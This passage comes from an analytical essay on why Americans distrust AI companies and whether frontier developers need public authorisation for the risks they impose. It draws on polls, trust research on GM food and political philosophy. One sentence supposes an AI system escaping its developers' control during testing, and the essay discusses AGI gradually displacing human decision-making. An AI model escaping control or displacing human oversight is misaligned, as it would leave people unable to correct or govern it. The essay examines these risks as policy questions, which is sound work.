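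People who can't check a claim tend to judge whoever is making it, and many judge technology companies by social media. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) lists a $17 billion settlement by Meta, which owns Facebook, among the causes of a growing backlash, alongside job fears and anger about data centres. According to Common Dreams (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said Americans always suspect that technology companies are "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

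### Left-wing and right-wing versions

On the left, the complaint is mostly about wealth and corporate power. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* says Gen Z sees the benefits of AI going to a concentrated technology sector "while the costs flow to everyone else". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on large new data centres. A Democratic-leaning woman quoted in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* said she used AI only in the ways "tech companies have foisted on me", and had changed search engines and email providers to avoid it.

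Donald Kendal gives a right-wing version of this view in the conservative outlet The Blaze. He traces the right's suspicion to years of fights over social media censorship and to companies that used their financial power to promote political causes. Many conservatives came to suspect, in his words, that "tech and finance elites want to run the country by proxy". He compares AI development to Russian roulette in which the people loading the gun ask the public to trust them.

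The two sides would want different things from a better developer. Kendal asks the industry to commit to free speech, individual liberty and personal autonomy, which a private company could do without changing its owners. He is nearly as uneasy about concentrating power in government, so a public laboratory would probably not reassure him. Someone who objects to a few companies collecting the profits would care much more about who owns the developer than about its stance on free speech.

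People in both parties share this suspicion. In the CBS poll, 83% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 75% of Republicans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. Democrats had been the more trusting party two years earlier, when 38% of them trusted AI companies, compared with 24% of Republicans, according to Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024). The questions were different, so Democrats may not really have become the less trusting party. If they did, one possible reason is that several technology executives had moved closer to President Trump in the meantime. Democrats would then have been reacting to the companies, since they had no obvious reason to change their minds about the software.

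### What people think of AI executives

In August 2026, the business channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a poll asking 1,088 people whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Lahiri reports in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* that majorities distrusted all nine. Distrust was lowest for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, at 65%, and highest, at 81%, for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Around 75% distrusted each of Amodei and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives figures of 79% for the investor Peter Thiel, 71% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for OpenAI's Sam Altman.

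Lahiri does not give the respondents' ages, but Wilkins reports that they were all American adults between 18 and 34. The poll therefore doesn't measure what Americans in general think of these nine people. Older Americans probably don't view them more favorably, since in the CBS poll, 71% of people under 30 thought AI companies were seeking more power for themselves, compared with about 80% of people aged 45 and over.

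A more serious weakness is that people apparently had to choose between "trust" and "don't trust". Nadella's 35% and 65% add up to 100%, so there seems to have been no option for people who had never heard of him. Many respondents may have been rating technology bosses in general. That would also help explain why Amodei, who has never run a social network, did slightly worse than Zuckerberg, who has run Facebook since its start. If people were mainly punishing executives for social media, Amodei should have done better than Zuckerberg.

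Young Americans may also distrust nearly everyone in power. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), another Generation Lab poll of the same age group, 36% of respondents said they trusted neither party more to bring down the cost of living, while 26% chose the Democrats and 22% the Republicans. Without a matching question about the heads of banks or drug companies, it is hard to know how much of the hostility to AI executives is about AI.

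The spoken answers in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) give a better idea of people's reasons. The question asked whether people had strong feelings about any of six named AI companies, and they gave their own reasons. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether a company put profit ahead of the public good. These are close to the complaints about profit and social media above. Competition between companies, which worries many specialists, was not among the main themes.

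Some respondents did distinguish between companies. Palantir and Musk's company xAI drew the most negative remarks, while several people praised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A 27-year-old Democrat from Ohio called OpenAI "traitors to humanity" for signing a deal with the military instead, and thought Anthropic deserved a medal. Opinions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, depended less on the product than on what people already thought of Musk. This is one of the clearest cases of people judging an AI system by its developer. But Musk was famous and divisive long before Grok existed, and few people feel as strongly about Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

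### Which developers people trust more

Before ChatGPT, Americans had a somewhat better opinion of technology companies. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a YouGov survey of 2,000 adults from June 2018. Each respondent rated their confidence in five organisations, drawn at random from a list of fifteen, to develop AI in the public's interest. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in technology companies.

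Facebook came last, with more than four in ten people having no confidence in it at all. Two months before the survey, Zuckerberg had testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. But Facebook had also done badly in a pilot survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran in 2017, before the scandal became widely known. People also trusted each big company less than they trusted "tech companies" as a group, so the wording of the question can change the result considerably.

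Zhang and Dafoe used OpenAI as their example of a non-profit developer. Within a year, OpenAI was restructuring to attract investors, with a cap on the investors' profits. This is a discouraging precedent for people who blame the profit motive, because an organisation that starts without that motive may later acquire it.

More recent figures come from the public relations firm Edelman, which surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. In Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 53% of Americans trusted scientists and technical experts who study AI to tell the truth about it, but only 43% trusted those who work for companies that help develop it. The ten-point difference is a rough measure of how much credibility experts lose by working for an AI company. In Britain the difference was 13 points. Only 27% of Americans trusted chief executives,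 so most of the distrust seems to fall on the people in charge.

### Does distrust cause the opposition?

Polls can't show whether distrust of the companies leads people to oppose AI, or dislike of AI leads them to distrust the companies. Researchers have argued over the same question about genetically modified (GM) food for more than twenty years.

The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist proposed that most people can't assess gene technology themselves, so they rely on how much they trust the institutions that use it. In his model, trust makes the technology look less risky and more beneficial, and people accept or reject it according to the risks and benefits they see. In the terms of the bet between citizen and owner, trust lowers p and raises b. He tested the model on 1,001 Swiss citizens in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (2000) and found that it fitted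 their answers very well. Trust didn't fully determine acceptance, though, since women reported more trust than men but saw less benefit in gene technology and were less willing to accept it.

The rival account holds that distrust expresses a general feeling about the technology. Someone who finds GM food repellent will rate it as risky and useless, and will also distrust whoever sells or regulates it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared the two accounts using three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food, and concluded that trust reflected how acceptable people found the food and did not determine it.

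In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) report an experiment with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They measured each person's attitude to genetic modification, then handed out information about it that they attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. The information changed few minds whichever source it was attributed to, whereas a trusted source should have been more persuasive if trust determined people's attitudes. People's existing attitudes largely determined how much they trusted the source.

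This is good evidence against the idea that a trusted spokesperson can win people over, but weaker evidence against the idea that the companies are the problem, because Frewer and colleagues changed who supplied the information, not who made the food. A person might ignore a leaflet from a consumer group but still change their mind if a public institute took over the product. Attitudes to GM food in Europe were also quite settled by then, while many Americans are still making up their minds about AI.

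Surveys find it so hard to settle the matter because both accounts predict the same answers. Imagine a survey of 100 people.

| | Support AI | Oppose AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the companies | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Distrust the companies | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Three-quarters of the people who trust the companies support AI, against one-quarter of those who don't. The table is consistent with two explanations. If trust causes support, a developer that everyone trusted would raise support from 45 percent to about 75 percent. If dislike of AI causes the distrust, support would stay at 45 percent, and the 55 percent who oppose AI would probably start to distrust the new developer too.

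Distrust and dislike could also reinforce each other. Rousselière and Rousselière (2009) warn that people may form their views on trust, risk and acceptability together, in which case a simple correlation can't separate them. A well-fitting model such as Siegrist's doesn't solve this, because a model with the causes and effects reversed can often fit the same answers about as well. Asking people for their reasons has a similar problem. *A differentiated account of the role of trust in consumers' acceptance* (2008) reports 60 German interviews in which people likely to accept GM food brought up trust much less often than people likely to reject it. Distrust may have led the second group to reject the food, or they may have already disliked it and found distrust a respectable reason to give. Siegrist's later review, *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), agrees that surveys reveal little about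 causes and calls for more experiments, such as randomised tests that change only the developer.

Zhang and Dafoe checked whether people who trusted companies, governments or international bodies to develop AI were more likely to support developing it, and found no relationship. The coefficient for companies was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.03, on a support scale from −2 to 2. This result fits neither Siegrist's account nor his critics', since both predict a link. It may have been too early to find one, because in 2018 most people had never knowingly used an AI system and had little reason to connect AI with particular companies. The analysis was also exploratory, and its reference group was universities and non-profits, so it may have shown only that trust in companies predicts support no better than trust in those institutions does. By late 2025, however, Bryson Gillette's survey found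 that distrust and opposition to superhuman AI went together.

In its report, Edelman concludes from a correlation that building trust will increase adoption of AI. Among Americans who trust AI, 43% embrace its growing use and 14% reject it. Among those who distrust AI, 3% embrace its growing use and 74% reject it. But the question was about trust in AI itself, which is hard to tell apart from liking it.

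### Distrust of government, and support for company limits

Americans also have little faith in the government to supervise the companies. In the CBS poll, 67% doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. Fox News (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. In Edelman's survey, 25% of Americans trusted government regulators to tell the truth about AI, about as many as trusted chief executives. As early as 2018, more Americans had confidence in technology companies to manage AI (41%) than in the federal government (26%).

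Some of this doubt reflects who is in office. Four in five Democrats in the CBS poll doubted government policy, while Republicans were almost evenly split. But Fox News found overall confidence largely unchanged since 2023, when Joe Biden was president. A different administration would therefore probably reassure some people and alarm others.

People can distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% thought it was doing too little. Zhang and Dafoe cite earlier research in which distrustful people supported regulation even when they thought their government was corrupt. They may well have thought flawed regulation was better than none. But wanting the government to regulate companies doesn't mean wanting it to build AI itself. Moving frontier AI into a federal laboratory would remove the profit motive, but much of the distrust would remain.

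No other institution is an obvious substitute, and there may be no developer that everyone would trust. In February 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,976 adults whom they trusted most with decisions about AI. The poll was for *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that is generally friendly to the technology industry. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%, followed by the military and AI companies with 14% each, and 25% weren't sure. In the CNBC poll, 36% wanted an independent expert body to set the rules.

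The result that fits this view least well also comes from the ITIF survey. In it, 67% of respondents thought private technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. When the trade-off was spelled out, 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access. People who saw the companies as the main danger would presumably not want them to overrule an elected government.

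The timing explains part of this. Morning Consult ran the survey on 25 February, while the Department of War was threatening Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Respondents were choosing between a company holding back and a government pressing ahead with surveillance and weapons that most of them disliked. They could also believe that companies have a responsibility to set limits without trusting them to do it. And 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Many Americans probably want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous use of AI and don't much mind who, so they would side with a company when it refuses and with a regulator when the company rushes ahead.

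Two of Edelman's other findings also count against putting all the blame on the companies. In its 2024 international survey, trust in the technology sector was 26 points higher than trust in AI. If people disliked AI mainly because of who makes it, the gap should be smaller, although "technology" also covers phones and laptops that people have liked for years. And when Edelman asked Americans in 2025 what would make them more enthusiastic about AI, 55% chose being able to fully trust the organisations developing it, while 64% chose evidence that AI was having a positive impact on the country. People are not very good at predicting what would change their minds, but their answers suggest that visible benefits would help at least as much as a more trustworthy developer.

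In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that leading AI companies exaggerated the dangers of AI to make their products seem powerful, for example by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and that a significant part of the public believed them. If he is right, some people fear AI because they believed these warnings, and they would be just as afraid if a more trustworthy developer repeated them.

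### The United States and China

Edelman's survey found that 17% of people in the United States embraced the growing use of AI and 49% rejected it, compared with 54% and 10% in China. The two countries differed just as much in their trust in the people behind the technology.

| Share who trust each to tell the truth about generative AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 71% | 88% |
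| Scientists who study AI | 53% | 87% |
| Experts employed by AI developers | 43% | 87% |
| Chief executives | 27% | 83% |
| Technology influencers | 27% | 84% |
| Government regulators | 25% | not asked |

This seems to fit the idea that trust in companies makes people accept AI. Private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build much of China's AI too, so private ownership alone can't explain why Americans are wary of it. Perhaps Chinese people trust companies because a powerful state keeps them under control. But Edelman did not ask about trust in government leaders or regulators in China, so we can't test that explanation with its survey.

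The Chinese answers are also suspiciously uniform. On Edelman's full list, trust ranges only from 80% for the heads of non-profits to 88% for friends and family, and a technology influencer scores about as well as a chief executive. Some respondents may have agreed with whatever statement they were shown, or may have been wary of criticising anyone in a survey. Oddly, 85% of the Chinese respondents who trust AI also agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not.

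A habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain the whole gap, because some of Edelman's questions made people choose between two opposite statements. In one, 54% of Americans and 26% of Chinese respondents expected generative AI to leave people like themselves behind. Chinese people may be more hopeful because their incomes have risen quickly for decades, because their news coverage is more positive, or because they expect to share in the gains. Any of these could raise both trust in companies and enthusiasm for AI, without one causing the other.

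Comparing countries doesn't settle whether the companies are the problem. In Edelman's survey, more Brazilians embraced AI than rejected it, by 35% to 24%, and 54% trusted chief executives on the subject, although they use many of the same American products. Yet Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that Brazil was among the most worried of 25 countries. Edelman's online sample may partly explain the difference, since Edelman warns that such samples tend to be younger, richer and more urban where fewer people have internet access. In Germany, companies have to follow the European Union's AI law, and Pew found that more people internationally trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States. But Germans were hardly more enthusiastic than Americans in Edelman's survey, with 16% embracing AI and 42% rejecting it.

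## The view that the public should have been asked

A person can think AI is a good bet, trust everyone who works at Anthropic, and still object that nobody gave the company the right to place the bet. This complaint is about who made the decision, and it rests on four premises:

1. Frontier AI companies expose everyone to a serious risk.
2. No individual can opt out of that risk.
3. Anyone who exposes people to a serious risk they can't opt out of needs authority from those people.
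4. The companies have no such authority.

If all four are true, the companies had no right to go ahead, even if the bet was good and their motives were decent. Suppose a man takes $1,000 from a neighbour's savings without asking and stakes it on a bet with a 60% chance of paying $3,000 and a 40% chance of paying nothing. The bet returns $1,800 on average, and he means to hand over all the winnings. Most people would still think he was wrong to take the money, even if he won. Similarly, if a careful developer cut the risk of catastrophe to 0.5%, AI would become a good bet for the citizen in the earlier example, but the citizen could still object that nobody had asked.

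The view that the public should have been asked doesn't imply that AI is bad or that anyone should stop building it, since the public might have said yes. It also allows exceptions for emergencies. Someone who breaks into a burning house to rescue a child doesn't have to find the owner first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes close to claiming such an exception when he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But an emergency excuses people from asking only while there is no time to ask, and ChatGPT had been on the market for four years when he wrote this.

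The journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox in 2024 that companies should ask the public for permission. Samuel was happy with AI that does one job well, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but objected to a few people's decision to try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose system that would outdo humans at reasoning.

### Is there a serious risk that nobody can escape?

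Businesses often harm people without needing their permission. A new supermarket can ruin the grocer across the road, and hardly anyone thinks the grocer should have been able to forbid it. Job losses from AI are therefore weaker support for the argument than they first seem, though their scale could make a difference. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Dario Amodei thinks AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A legislature might reasonably want to decide about a change that large, even if no single worker has a right to stop it.

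A catastrophe is a better basis for the argument, because it would affect even people who had never used a chatbot. Banning every American AI product wouldn't protect a country from it either. The argument is therefore strongest for catastrophic harms, but these are also the hardest to prove. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is extremely unlikely can reasonably reject the first premise.

Amodei has two replies. The first, from his November essay, is that AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems, and he believes the right choices can make it very small. He may be right, but that doesn't settle who should judge when the risk is small enough.

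Amodei's other reply is that Anthropic makes the world safer by setting an example that its rivals copy. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 5% without the company and is 4% with it. Anthropic could then claim to have removed a percentage point of risk and added none. But if there are five companies and each makes the same claim about the other four, the public faces a 4% risk that no company admits to imposing. The public could still complain about the five as a group, since together they created the race that each gives as its reason for taking part. Amodei also concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic could be increasing the risk overall.

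Part of the danger may come before deployment. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal systems can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. If a system could escape its developers' control during testing, a public vote on whether to release it would come too late. Anyone who accepts the consent argument for that kind of danger should want the public to authorise the training as well.

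### A veto for everyone would forbid ordinary life

The third premise is the hardest to state correctly. If it means that each person has to agree, it forbids almost everything. It would forbid driving, for example, because drivers slightly endanger pedestrians without asking them.

Unanimity is out of reach even for popular projects. If each of 10,000 people in a town has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a new bus route, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. In a country of 340 million people, a project that only one person in a million opposed would still face 340 vetoes. Blocking a project can also impose risks on people without their consent. For example, blocking a new medicine exposes sick people to a risk of death they haven't agreed to. If everyone could veto every risk, both releasing the medicine and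 withholding it would be wrong.

If a project needed the consent of everyone it might put at risk, any one of them could block it. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff called this the problem of paralysis in a 2012 survey of the ethics of risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks informed consent works in a hospital because a doctor can ask each patient separately and respect each refusal. An engineering project affects a whole group, and often no one knows exactly who is in it. Asking people to accept or reject a finished plan also gives them no part in drawing up a better one.

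Hansson proposed a different rule in 2003. Under it, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair social practice that benefits the person who bears it. Driving meets this condition fairly well because drivers endanger each other about equally and nearly everyone benefits from the roads, including people who only receive deliveries.

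AI does less well on Hansson's test, because the companies expose the public to a possible catastrophe and face no comparable risk from the public. The owner in the earlier example also gains twenty times as much as the citizen if all goes well. However, a company could pass the test by sharing the gains widely, without holding a vote. Someone who would be satisfied with that objects more to an unfair bargain than to the lack of consultation or authorisation.

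Utilitarian critics see no need for a special right of this kind. They consider a risk acceptable if its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. At a 2% risk, the earlier bet was worth +176 to an owner and −10.2 to a citizen. In a society with ten citizens to every owner, each group of eleven therefore has a total of 176 − 102 = +74. The bet passes the utilitarian test, although ten of the eleven people would be better off without it. Hansson's rule avoids this result because it applies to each person's position separately.

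A more practical criticism is that Hansson's test is vague, so people will disagree about whether a practice is fair or benefits everyone. A company that applied the test to its own product would probably conclude that the product passed. Somebody else therefore has to apply it, and in a democracy that is normally an elected body or an agency that answers to one.

Under collective authorisation, everyone has a vote but no one person can block a decision. A pedestrian who hates cars may never have agreed to them, but has the same say as any driver in electing the legislators who set speed limits, require licences and can tighten the rules. On this reading, the third premise requires AI companies to get permission from a body the public can vote out, rather than from every individual.

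A vote does not make every risk acceptable. A majority could put all the waste dumps in one poor district, and the people there would still have a legitimate complaint. Irreversible risks are especially hard to settle by vote, because voters normally accept defeat knowing they may win next time. If 51% of the public voted to accept a 5% chance of extinction, the other 49% might never get a chance to reverse the decision. Requiring a two-thirds majority would protect them better, but it would also let 34% of voters block a cure for cancer.

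### Who would have to be asked

Samuel closes with an old Roman proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all." In the emperor Justinian's law code, the maxim applied to a much smaller matter, where guardians who jointly managed a child's affairs all had to agree before they could end the arrangement. Political theorists now defend a broader version, the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

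The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is appealing but hard to apply. As the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who gets to vote. To be sure of leaving nobody out, a vote would have to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for AI means everyone in the world.

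Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly fair American referendum on superhuman AI would leave about 96% of the people at risk without a vote. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, one of the AI employees who called for government action in July 2026, wrote that "as a foreign national" he saw an effort supported by the United States as existential. Ryan presumably can't vote for the government he was appealing to, and neither can most of the people whom American AI could harm.

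Giving a vote only to people who have to obey the resulting law would be simpler, but it fits the consent argument badly. Americans could decide about American companies without a global election. However, the consent argument starts from the danger people face, and a farmer in Peru is in as much danger from a runaway AI system as a farmer in Ohio.

Treaties are the nearest existing substitute for a global vote. Samuel points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as proof that governments can restrict technologies that threaten everybody. But these are rather poor examples of asking the public first. The United States had built and used nuclear weapons more than twenty years before the non-proliferation treaty, after a wartime project so secret that most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for. Treaties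 also let unelected governments speak for their citizens.

Future people can't vote. They have the most to lose from extinction, since they would never exist, but they could also lose from delaying AI if that left them without treatments it would have found. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations and advises public bodies but can't block their decisions. Such an official can make sure someone asks what future people would want, but can only guess the answer.

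These difficulties weaken any claim that a particular vote would be fully legitimate, but they do little to justify companies deciding alone. A vote that excludes foreigners and future people still has more authority than a decision made only by a company's board.

### The case for a democratic decision on AGI

*AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) makes the argument in more political terms than Samuel's journalistic essay. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They define AGI as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. Such a system could change the economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. In a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. Lazar and Pascal therefore call it "self-evidently undemocratic"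 to let a few companies pursue AGI on their own.

Most debate about AI policy is about guardrails, rules that make the technology safer as companies build it. Lazar and Pascal think guardrails are necessary, but that governments should first have asked whether the public wants AGI at all. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decide not to develop a technology.

Lazar and Pascal also argue that consultation isn't enough. They give credit to companies that have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave, but "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because the company still decides which questions to ask. It can ask a thousand people how its chatbot should talk about abortion without ever asking them whether it should train the next one. And when investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, Lazar and Pascal expect them to set the agenda,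 whatever the company's legal structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after investors and most of the staff revolted.

If the public did decide in favour of AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones. That would add one developer without a profit motive, but the private companies would still be racing each other. Deep public oversight, which Lazar and Pascal also want, would do more to answer the objection that nobody asked the public.

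Their most distinctive argument is that AGI would need a public decision even if it worked exactly as intended and came from a perfectly trustworthy company. If it were better than people at running agencies, courts and schools, governments would have good reasons to hand it one task after another, and eventually to let it choose the priorities too. Voters would then no longer govern, even though nobody had seized power and each step might have been sensible. Making the system safe wouldn't prevent this, because people who could overrule a machine often stop bothering when it usually gets things right.

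The argument is missing a step where it uses the word "self-evidently". Nobody held a vote on electric power, the contraceptive pill or the internet, and few people now think their inventors had no right to introduce them. Samuel answers that earlier inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity, and that consulting the whole of society was hardly possible before mass communications. His first point works only for people who already believe the threat is real. Lazar and Pascal's argument depends less on the threat, but they have to show that a technology's influence on society is by itself a reason for a vote, even though the pill had great influence and few people object that it was introduced without one.

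Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same argument much more angrily. It compares the AI companies to a fertiliser maker whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely step in before anyone discussed whether it improved crop yields. The comparison works for people who think AI executives mean what they say about extinction. But Truthdig goes too far in predicting that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise. In the polls, many more people want AI to slow down than want it to stop, so a real vote might well allow it with conditions.

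### Has the public already decided, through Congress?

The most direct philosophical opposition is Johannes Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), which argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI. One of his five objections is that wider participation doesn't meet any real need for legitimacy. A company that uses AI to recommend films, for example, hardly needs public approval. He also thinks extra participation would duplicate existing institutions, and that it takes time and money, which some people can spare more easily than others. A citizen with two jobs and small children is unlikely to attend many hearings on AI. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that govern AI more democratic than invite the public into every decision.

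This threatens the consent argument less than it seems to, because Himmelreich objects to broad and direct participation, while the third premise needs only authority from a body that represents the public. Lazar and Pascal also accept representation. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to eight sceptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. The phrase could cover both an elected Congress licensing frontier AI and a citizens' assembly inside OpenAI.

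Himmelreich's point about existing institutions leads to a stronger reply, that the public has already been represented. In a free country, companies may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and elected legislators decide what it forbids. Congress has held hearings on AI for years and could have required a licence for every chatbot. If it decided not to, the companies have the same authority to act as any other business. A defender could add that society would get far fewer inventions if every inventor needed prior approval. This is the reasoning behind permissionless innovation, the principle that new technologies should be allowed by default and regulated only after harm is shown.

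Legislators have made some decisions about AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that 38 states had adopted transparency or safety measures. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. But when CBS News interviewed Amodei in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to test their products for safety. In September 2026, after several technology executives had asked for regulation, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that their warnings were meeting "political intransigence" in Washington.

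Inaction by Congress is weak evidence of approval because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If 59 senators want to require a licence for frontier AI and 41 don't, the bill fails and the companies carry on. But if the law already required the Senate to approve each new frontier system under the same 60-vote rule, the 41 senators who favour the companies could not get any system approved. The outcome would differ because the other side would need the 60 votes, even though every senator held the same opinion.

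Still, the public has some say in this, because senators choose to keep the 60-vote rule and voters choose the senators. If legislative silence never counted as authorisation, bicycles would be unauthorised too. A more reasonable test is whether legislators had a real chance to consider the risk and whether voters could see what they decided. By that test, the case that Congress had authorised AI was very weak in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT with little public warning. It has grown stronger with each year that Congress has known about the danger and done little.

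### What the leaders say about their own mandate

Some company leaders agree that nobody authorised them. Amodei told CBS News in the November 2025 interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Rogelberg reports that when the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He gave this as a reason for regulation but did not offer to stop in the meantime.

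Altman raised the same objection in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. In an interview with The New Yorker, as quoted by Truthdig, he said OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, which would have gone beyond consultation. He added that if he weren't involved himself, he would want to know why these people "get to decide what happens to me". OpenAI never created the board.

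Altman's later statements use the language of popular control in a different sense. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* takes its title from an August 2026 podcast interview with him. He meant that society and AI should develop together, with people adapting as the systems improve. He also criticised those who would give up a lot of liberty for safety, and TechRadar describes him as opposed to government regulation of AI. On this view, people control AI by deciding how to use it, much as shoppers control what a supermarket sells by deciding what to buy. But shoppers can't authorise a risk on behalf of everyone else.

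The month before, staff of frontier AI companies had made a more political request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI would soon do most AI research and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to control it. The letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

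The signatories explained that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that "society at large" might need the option to buy time, but they did not ask for a public vote. In a personal comment, Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google, came closer to arguing that the public should consent. She wrote that if AI is going to change as much as electricity did, "we better be intentional about how it is introduced to the world".

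On 12 September, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman agreed within hours and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. On 29 September the companies signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves. Because the agreement was voluntary, the companies still had the final decision.

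Several leaders spoke again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how far it gets ahead of people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, dismissed the statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but if the limits "evolve", as Altman and Brockman put it, somebody has to decide when to move them.

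People who complain that nobody asked them want voters to be in charge of the companies. This is easy to confuse with what Hassabis, Altman and Brockman mostly want, which is for human beings to stay in charge of machines. Their wish would be satisfied if five executives kept perfect control of superhuman AI, but that would be a disaster for anyone who wants voters to be in charge.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

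Amodei's November essay goes further than the others towards a public decision. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he outlines a law for frontier AI, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". According to VandeHei and Allen, companies would have to assess their systems' risks, submit to independent audits and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new system to develop the next one. The government could block a company from training or releasing a system.

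A government power to refuse would meet the consent argument's requirement for authorisation, at least for Americans. Anthropic's recent restraint did not meet it. Amodei confirmed that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic chose the length of that delay by itself, though people who fear AI may be glad of it. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this too leaves the judgement to Anthropic.

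Critics accuse him of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, made the charge within days, arguing that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that "big labs can absorb" and small firms can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its sales on it, while a start-up with sales of $50 million would spend 40%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation in 2025, when Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that used its AI. He thought the company was frightening legislators into regulating freely downloadable AI models out of existence.

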